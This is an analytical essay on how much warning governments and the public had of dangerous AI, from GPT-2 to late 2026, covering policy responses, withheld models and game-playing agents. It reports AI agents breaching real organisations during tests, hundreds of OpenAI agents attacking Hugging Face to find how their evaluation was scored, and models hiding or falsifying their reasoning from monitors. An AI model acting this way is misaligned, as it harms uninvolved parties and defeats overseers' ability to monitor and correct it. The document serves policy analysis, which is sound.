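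An exchange below Newport's post illustrates how hard it was for users to judge AI's progress. An academic in a very specialised field complained that ChatGPT was terrible at nearly all of their work. Their employer provided only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. Another reader promised a huge improvement from GPT-5's reasoning mode, so the academic tried it. The answer was possibly better than the old model's, but still confidently wrong, with invented references. The academic had been judging AI by outdated models, but the new one couldn't do the job either.

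Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that predictions of catastrophe depended on one model improving itself and leaving the others far behind, whereas the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. In the longer text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he didn't deny that AI was improving strongly, and he allowed that the race could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes him and a commentator who replied that the supposed proof was OpenAI's decision to call a cheap, fast model GPT-5.

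The retort has some merit. OpenAI already had an unreleased reasoning model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Sacks was comparing products, and similar products are good evidence that companies are closely matched only if they sell something near their best. Still, his main claim holds up for August 2025, because no company was far ahead of the others.

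Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* defended iterative deployment in general. It credited the earlier releases with helping policymakers understand the pace of progress, but warned that GPT-5 might have undone much of that work. People had learned to expect each new GPT number to mean a much bigger model, and this one was a refinement. The newsletter pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's exponential trend, but predicted that preparing for powerful AI would now seem less urgent.

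It is hard to tell whether the launch changed any policy. The Trump administration had been arguing for fewer constraints on AI since January, so GPT-5 may only have given it another argument. But the launch undermines the assumption that each release brings public understanding closer to the truth. A disappointing product can lengthen the recognition delay R in the warning-time formula, because people who had half believed the warning stop believing it.

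In June 2024 Lovely predicted that models like GPT-5 would disappoint, but he withdrew the prediction in January 2025 because of o3. By August the public was as disappointed as he had first expected, while METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about three and a half times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Alarms that people learn to dismiss

Disappointment can lead people to ignore a warning, and habit may do the same. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares name the effect after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI before the technology justifies it, and other people correctly dismiss it. When the technology later improves enough to justify the alarm, it is hard to raise again because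 society has learned that this worry is foolish.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bing's chatbot writing about engineering deadly viruses, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceiving researchers who were testing them, and a system from the company Sakana trying to edit its own code to get more time for its task. They accept that these systems were weak and that nobody knows whether they were scheming or playing a role. They think this weakness and uncertainty caused the incidents to undermine later warnings. They describe AI crossing a dull reddish-brown line before it crosses a bright red one, with companies and governments getting used to ignoring the line as its colour slowly brightens.

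In the Lemoine effect, the predicted behaviour does occur, but in a harmless form, and people draw the wrong lesson from it about the dangerous form. The worry in 2023 was instead that people would tire of predictions that failed to come true.

The same silence has a simpler explanation, which weakens the argument. People who are not alarmed by a minor incident may be judging it correctly, and may react strongly to a serious one. To show that minor incidents had made people harder to alarm, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to compare their reaction to a serious incident with that of people who had never heard of the minor ones, and they offer no such comparison. Americans' general unease about AI also did not fade in these years.

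Machine consciousness is a stronger example, because companies got used to the evidence and also changed it. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, which told the models not to make definite claims about their own experience. Such instructions may be sensible, since a chatbot trained on human writing can claim feelings without having any. But if a later model did have something like experience, its users would be less likely to hear about it than Lemoine was.

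### What companies had and the public did not

In 2025, two groups warned that the public might soon lose sight of the best models altogether. About a year later, companies began withholding models because of what they could do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in April that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. His essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is about what would happen if a company had built AGI but not yet announced it. He expected the company's leaders to keep quiet for longer than usual, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the AGI to automate their own research and build more powerful systems.

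A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI that was far more capable than people and had goals its developers hadn't intended, but that those in charge wrongly believed was safe. He also feared the power that even a safe AI would give them.

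The same delay also hides more improvement when progress is faster. If horizons double every 196 days, a model that the company has had for nine months can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best model the public knew of when the gap opened. If they double every 89 days, it can handle tasks more than eight times as long.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined why companies might keep models in-house for longer. It was written mostly by staff at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The paper argued that an AI able to do the work of AI researchers could be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. Keeping it private would also keep competitors from using or studying it. A company with such a model might therefore cut back its releases just as its systems became most important for outsiders to understand.

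Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence of a trend, because companies publish little about internal use. They noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so some of its staff already had GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT. Another developer, Safe Superintelligence, planned to release nothing before it reached superintelligence. Stix and colleagues also warned that internal models might undergo less testing and have weaker safeguards than released ones, though they had no public evidence either way.

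They wanted companies to test models for scheming before using them internally, to limit which employees could use them and for what, and to set up boards to supervise their use. Companies would also describe the capabilities of internal models to selected government agencies. Kokotajlo wanted the public to know too. A company whose models reached certain scores would post its best internal results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and publish its reasons for thinking it was not endangering anyone.

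The main objection to such openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo once believed this himself, but he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that China's government would find out what was happening anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison works less well for competition between American companies, which presumably can't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Announcing an internal result shows competitors that the result is possible and which research to copy, and may help them raise money to do so. Giving outsiders access to the model might also let competitors train their own models on its answers. If every company had to disclose, none would lose much ground to the others, but the whole field might speed up.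 Disclosure would then shorten W, the warning time, as well as R. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. The confidential reports to a government that Stix and colleagues proposed would give away much less, but the warning would then depend on what the government did with them.

### Whether users were right to be unimpressed

One reply to Lovely is that people could see the progress if they looked for it. OpenAI announced o3's test scores before the public could use the model, and anyone could read METR's chart for free. With major releases, developers generally publish a *system card*, a document that describes a model's capabilities and the safety tests it went through. An official who read these sources in August 2025 did not have to judge GPT-5 by how it felt to use. This reply is a good defence of the specialists' position, but anyone who makes it accepts that trying the product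 was no longer enough. It also applies to few of the models that companies keep to themselves, since system cards normally accompany a release.

Another reply is that users were right and test scores overstated progress. Transformer also reported METR research that found AI agents in early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes, because it lacked proper tests or was poorly written. METR concluded that automatic scoring, which many benchmarks rely on, may overestimate how well such agents perform in practice. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman, told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models.

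Before any of this happened, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl had argued that a model may be able to do something without doing it reliably enough for people to stop checking. They asked readers to imagine a food delivery app that worked only 80% of the time. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes fits this explanation well. A firm that needs four successes out of five could trust it only with tasks of up to about half an hour, even if it sometimes did well on longer ones. They also advised against deferring to industry insiders, who have a commercial interest in talking up progress.

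Users' experience is therefore reasonable evidence about how much AI is changing ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about danger, because someone using an AI agent to break into a computer can often fail and try again. If an agent has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, three independent attempts have about an 81% chance of producing at least one success. A business would have to check all three results, but an attacker needs only one attempt to work before anyone notices the failures.

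Some users did notice the change, mostly people who gave models long programming tasks. In January 2026 the software developer Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better but had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many much harder coding problems became solvable. People who used the same models for simpler tasks, such as planning a holiday, would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

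## 2026: agents acting without permission, withheld models and the length of the warning

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let very few organisations use it, but officials reacted within days. AISI published its test results, and British ministers wrote to businesses about preparing for serious attacks. Hardly any of these officials could try the model, so they acted on what Anthropic and AISI told them.

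OpenAI had also withheld a model, GPT-2, in 2019, and some academics suspected it did so to get attention. That suspicion was harder to defend in 2026, because a government body had itself run the withheld model. The recognition delay R in the warning-time formula was only a few days for British ministers.

But R can start only once people know that a model exists. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic therefore had the model for about five to nine weeks before announcing it.

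The ministers were preparing for criminals who might misuse such a model. That same month, Anthropic's models began breaking into the computers of real organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. Anthropic did not disclose this until the end of July.

### Four incidents and when outsiders heard of them

The table lists four cases from 2026 in which AI agents took actions on real systems without permission from anyone with authority over those systems. "By" marks the latest possible date of discovery. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is given as a range.

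| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Breach involving Google's AI | May | by September | Google confirmed it in September | 93–152 days |
| AI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | by 10 September | Australian government told on 10 September | 84 days |
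| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July (the victim); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (the attack) | 5 days, or 9 until OpenAI traced it to its own agents |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI had worked out whose agents were responsible. It was the only one of the four incidents that outsiders heard about within a month. The delay in the Medicare case is the most troubling because the system belonged to a government, and officials can't protect a portal against something they haven't heard about.

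A delay of 84 days also matters more when AI is improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling in under five months. At that rate, that length would have grown by at least 47% between the Medicare incident and the day the Australian government found out.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that AI systems will act dangerously on their own than the incidents involving Anthropic's models. People had asked those models to demonstrate hacking, and a human mistake put real organisations within reach. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how their test was scored. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises OpenAI's earlier account, in which its models broke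 in to cheat on an evaluation. The goal was petty on either account, but hundreds of agents pursued it against a real company that had no part in the test.

### How long the warning was

The warning period can reasonably end with the attack on Hugging Face, which was both an unauthorised action on real systems and a cyber operation whose steps no person chose. Warning time, W, is then 43 months counting from ChatGPT, 89 months from GPT-2, and 40 months from GPT-4. Ending the period at Anthropic's breaches in April would shorten each figure by about three months.

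The next table compares these figures with the number of months that California's SB 53 and the European Union's enforcement powers took to come into effect. That number is R plus the response time P, and the margin is W minus both.

| Start of the warning | W | SB 53 in force after | Margin | EU enforcement after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 89 | 83 | +6 | 90 | −1 |
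| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 43 | 37 | +6 | 44 | −1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 40 | 34 | +6 | 41 | −1 |

(All figures are in months, to the nearest month.)

The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. That gap is the same whether the world had three years' notice or seven, because an earlier start lengthens the warning and the delay before governments acted by the same amount. People who disagree about the start date are therefore disagreeing about how slow governments were.

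The start date matters more for judging what governments could have done. A legislature that had started work on a law in response to GPT-2 and taken the same 44 months would have finished in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But its only evidence would have been a program that drifted into gibberish after a few paragraphs, and many language researchers would have said a law wasn't worth the effort. The law might also have been poor, since nobody in 2019 had seen the kind of agent it would need to control.

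Europe's powers began three weeks after the attack, but even if they had begun on 1 July, they would hardly have stopped the agents on 11 July, because investigations take time and fines come after the event. SB 53 had been in force for six months and didn't stop them either, because it requires developers to report on risks but lets them decide how to isolate a test. A rule requiring outside inspectors to approve the isolation before such a test began might have helped. No government had such a rule in July or in December, so that measure is already more than four months late.

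Much smaller measures did arrive in time. The British letter to businesses went out about three months before the attack, though nobody has shown that it prevented anything.

### Whether alarming events make governments act

Many people who worry about AI have hoped for a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe but might prompt a serious response. They reason that governments will not ignore a disaster, even if they ignore a trend.

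In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued from the COVID-19 pandemic that governments would waste such a chance. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, and he thought a sane response would include a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, governments went on funding this research even though it had very little money or public enthusiasm behind it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and its dangers are harder to explain, so he saw no reason to expect governments to handle it better.

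His readers objected that the pandemic was only one case. Governments had acted on the Year 2000 computer bug before it did much damage, and the United States had helped to secure nuclear weapons after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Another reader, who had watched Congress drop $30 billion of pandemic funding from a bill, thought a lack of grass-roots campaigning was partly to blame, and that campaigners could fix this.

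A colleague of Soares's counted only much worse events as warning shots, those that killed at least about 300 people, a tenth of the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If one happened in 2023 and AGI arrived in 2050, the colleague gave an 85% chance that the warning shot would make no major difference to humanity's prospects, a 12% chance that it would make them a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. The colleague called these numbers very unreliable, and reached them by reasoning that an event can frighten people without teaching them how a complicated problem works, so they may rush into bad rules that are hard to undo.

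Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks warning shots work only on people who are ready for them. In her view, people have to know beforehand what information would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly when an event provides it, and be able to tell from it what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. Hospitals at first blame power cuts and faulty software updates, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she had spent years thinking about what it would mean if a computer could talk.

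The incidents of 2026 fall far short of the colleague's threshold, but the response was quick and large.

- Congress: By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from tests, as Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported. In late October, twenty of them asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.
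- Companies: OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* confirms that in September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down.
- Employees: Staff at frontier laboratories wrote an open letter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, connects with the same debate. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)
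- The White House: On 29 September six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left the door open to regulation.
- Diplomacy: The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking about AI.

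None of this is compulsory. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Soares has therefore been right about legislation so far. He was also said to place more hope in companies than in governments, and companies did make the costliest early moves. But it is too soon for the lack of new laws to count for much. A reader with experience of policy work had told Soares that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform, and at the start of December less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

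Elmore's account fits the details better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Unless that question came straight from the incident reports, somebody in Congress had already thought about how AI systems might cooperate against their developers. Politicians who had not thought about this had no obvious next step, and they disagreed about what it should be. Trump encouraged the companies to police themselves, while House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, which needed the consent of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

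Her prediction of confusion was less accurate. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within about a week, and few people disputed the cause. Minor incidents also did not simply make people dismissive, as Soares and Yudkowsky had feared they would. Reactions in Congress, at least, were more urgent in November than in August.

### Unreleased models that some staff consider unsafe

A news report about models that lawmakers couldn't see prompted those November reactions. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be safely released. The report relied on more than two dozen sources, all unnamed.

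According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. In internal tests, these models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control. The companies had been monitoring models by having them write out their reasoning before acting, but the most advanced ones had begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking. The sources partly blamed reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, and more capable models cheat better.

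Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, and some wanted to stop training new models. Others discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Mills notes that unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point. Researchers had warned in 2025 that companies might keep their best models private for competitive reasons. Safety is a better reason to withhold models, but outsiders would see just as little of them.

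Named sources support parts of the report. OpenAI wrote six days later that models had "become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. The companies had also published some of what the unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Ya Libnan adds that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, though it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

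The unnamed sources are still the basis for the most alarming claims, including that some models were impossible to contain in tests and that models wrote cover stories for their monitors. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources are a lot for one news story, but people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. IBTimes UK also notes that the report included no response from executives to the allegation about profit.

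Several senators treated the report as settled fact. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Mark Kelly asking for independent examiners inside the companies immediately. Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put the matter off until the following year, and Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in advanced AI development. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly. His may be the most useful suggestion, because testimony would let Congress question people whose claims it can't otherwise check.

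Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips most developers use, called safety fears a distraction, though he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its training

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text at the end of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Neither a chatbot nor an anonymous source can supply this kind of evidence.

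A model reads a passage one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. For *N* tokens, its average error is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where Σ adds up the logarithms for all the tokens. Pachocki calls L *log-perplexity*, and a lower figure means better prediction. It is easier to picture as a probability. A model with log-perplexity L gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L), if the figures use natural logarithms as is usual.

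| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI calculated these figures on its own internal computer code, so they don't directly measure how well a model predicts a novel or a news report.

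A rise from 40% to 47% in the probability a model gives the right token doesn't suggest that the model could settle questions mathematicians had thought about for years. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity, and he doesn't know what will appear next. Falling log-perplexity can therefore provide strategic warning that something is coming, but it doesn't show what to prepare for.

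The published graph also shows that pretraining scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on thezvi's blog. Cal Newport was therefore largely right in 2025 that training larger models on more text had stopped delivering big gains, at least at OpenAI. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pretraining then improved sharply in 2026, and the graph shows another gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

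OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which might affect the graph's comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Pachocki notes that log-perplexity doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do.

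He expects the pace to increase again. After watching a model answer one open mathematical question after another, he thinks AI could produce similarly rapid improvements in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He doubts that research on alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring (checking that they do) would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a log-perplexity that none of them will go beyond until they can better understand and monitor their models.

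Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help OpenAI's competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2025 had asked companies to publish their best internal results, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic.

### The fourth anniversary of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators working at each developer. It would also let the government block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to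 be relaxed as safety techniques improve.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the delay. One reader there pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

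Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic changed something in its schedule, because the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But it questions how much Anthropic sacrificed. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The newsletter thinks index funds that had to buy the shares that day may explain part of the rise.

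David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That may be a fair criticism of fixed costs such as audits, but it applies less well to a power to stop the largest training runs, which small companies don't conduct.

### If the dangerous ability is still to come

The margins for Hugging Face assume that dangerous autonomy arrived in July. OpenAI contained its agents once it had identified them, so a reader may reasonably prefer to end the warning period when AI systems can resist human control at scale. By that definition, the warning period has not ended. ChatGPT had been public for 48 months by the end of November 2026, so the margin for the EU's enforcement powers is at least plus four months and will keep growing until AI systems can resist control at that scale.

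A new American law would have less time to spare. If the Congress elected in November starts work in January 2027 and takes about 38 months, as the EU did from its parliament's 2023 proposals to enforcement, the law would take effect in March 2030. That would be too late if the surge Pachocki describes comes in 2027 and quickly leads to AI that people can't control, though he predicted only the surge. Congress might pass export controls sooner. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that lawmakers were negotiating in late November to add restrictions on AI chips to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year.

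Unlike other measures, a slowdown lengthens W itself. How much time it can add depends on who joins. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, they could add about that much time before Chinese models became the most advanced.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this is nowhere near enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks careful companies and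 good rules can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, American law can't provide that much time without Chinese agreement. The incident channel and the talks announced in September come closest to such an agreement so far, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

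## If reinforcement-learning agents had improved mainly inside laboratories

Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that a few years earlier, it had seemed that developers would reach AGI by training RL agents from scratch in a wide range of games and simulated worlds, rather than through language models. Such agents would have learned to maximise simple scores, such as surviving or winning, and wouldn't have known much about human values.

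He was explaining why AI now looked easier to make safe, but the comparison also matters to whether chatbots gave early warning. The claim that they did implies that people would otherwise have had less warning, and agents of this kind are the most obvious alternative. Several such agents played games in public in the years before ChatGPT, so there is some evidence of how outsiders reacted.

### The AlphaGo shock

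In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live and that the match's hashtag drew 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The YouTube audience was much smaller, peaking at 99,896 during the first game, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Google had an interest in stressing the match's popularity, but even a tenth of the reported Chinese audience would be large for a technical demonstration.

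South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced the same month that the country would invest about $860 million in its AI industry by 2020. Her officials can hardly have designed the whole programme in a few days, so the AlphaGo match may have affected the announcement more than the plan. But Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* reports that she publicly said the country was lucky, because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it how much AI mattered while there was still time.

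In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in China. Fewer people could watch this time. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported that neither the video site Youku nor the state broadcaster showed the match, and that keen fans had to follow it through side channels. Yet on 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The investor Kai-Fu Lee, writing for the Asia Society, pointed out that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 came less than two months after Ke's last defeat.

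The evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan is weaker than AlphaGo's fame suggests. Quartz cites a *New York Times* report in which two unnamed professors who had advised China on AI said that the Go defeats played a role. An article from the think tank CNAS (2017) calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", but it relies on the same two professors. The match against Lee was probably more important than the later one, because a government is unlikely to write a plan for almost every field of AI in under two months. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the plan. AlphaGo may therefore have led officials to do sooner what they would have done anyway.

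Game-playing agents therefore drew notice, and one got a cabinet's attention even though the state broadcaster hadn't shown the match. But the two governments treated AI mainly as an industry in which they might fall behind. Investors took a similar view, and by Lee's account Chinese firms supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than American firms for the first time.

Later agents had less effect outside gaming and technology. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019, and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals at StarCraft II, a war game. (AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by imitating human games, though not human text.) There is little sign that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar influenced any government. According to *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile of OpenAI in The Atlantic, the public heard little about the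 company for years, and Altman's appointment as chief executive, also in 2019, was barely a story.

Forecasters weren't much more excited. The profile reports that around the start of 2020, when all three agents had already beaten professionals, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2050. By mid-2023 it was about 2026. Such forecasters follow AI closely and had certainly heard of AlphaGo, but it took language models to change their minds. They may have been right to wait, if language models were closer to AGI and not just easier to judge.

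### What a winning score leaves out

A match is a poor measure even of how quickly an agent is improving. Under the Elo system, which many chess and Go organisations use to rate players, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win this share of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose one agent is 400 Elo points stronger than the human champion and its successor is 800 points stronger. The older agent would win about 91% of games against the champion, so it would win a three-game match 3–0 about 75% of the time. The new agent would win 99% of games and 97% of matches 3–0. Spectators would most likely see the same 3–0 score in both cases, even though the new agent would beat the old one in ten games out of eleven.

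The result also concerns only one game. A Go agent receives the position of the stones and returns a move, so nobody can ask it to plan a journey or explain a contract. OpenAI's researchers hoped for broader skills from Dota 2, where players fight on several fronts across a large map. But according to *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, the agent's skill never carried over to other settings. Its victories therefore did not mean that it was close to general AI.

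Text prediction, by contrast, gave OpenAI's models skills that their developers hadn't chosen. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher there, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single artificial neuron turned out to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained the network to detect this. GPT-2 could later translate to some extent without special training on paired translations. People can therefore learn something about a language model's general ability by asking it a hundred unrelated questions, while watching a hundred games of Go would show them only how well a program plays Go.

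Leike was describing agents that would train on many games, and outsiders could have learned more from them. Developers could have kept some games out of training and measured how long an agent needed to learn them. A steady fall in that time would have been a real sign of growing general ability, but specialists would have had to explain it, as they do with METR's time horizons.

### Three other histories

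In reality, the leading systems used ordinary language, and companies released them. Changing one or both of those facts gives three alternative scenarios. In the *public matches* scenario, the leading systems are game-trained agents, and developers demonstrate them publicly, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. In the *hidden agents* scenario, the same agents stay in the laboratory until they can do useful work. In the *hidden chatbots* scenario, developers build language models but keep them private for years.

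| Course | Staff at the developer | Specialists elsewhere | Governments and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public matches | Scores and the agents' behaviour, as they change | Published results from about 2016 | Who won each match, but little about what comes next |
| Hidden agents | Scores and recordings of what the agents did | Rumours, job adverts and chip orders | Almost nothing until a product or an accident |
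| Hidden chatbots | What the models can do, and what they write | GPT-3 from 2020, then mostly rumours | Almost nothing until about November 2027 |

Public matches would have given specialists a long warning. Counting from Lee Sedol's defeat, they could have claimed more than ten years' notice of an attack in July 2026. Other people would have known that something was improving, because each match would have made the news, but they would have found it much harder to tell when agents were about to become useful, or dangerous, outside games. In the warning-time formula, both W and the recognition delay R could have been long.

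Almost everybody would have been worse off if agents had improved out of public view, including the laboratories' own employees. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 could describe models that wrote misleading accounts of their reasoning, because staff had been reading those accounts. An agent that had never learned a language would have written no such accounts. A worried employee could have reported that an agent had done something strange in a simulation, but a journalist or senator would have struggled to judge whether it mattered.

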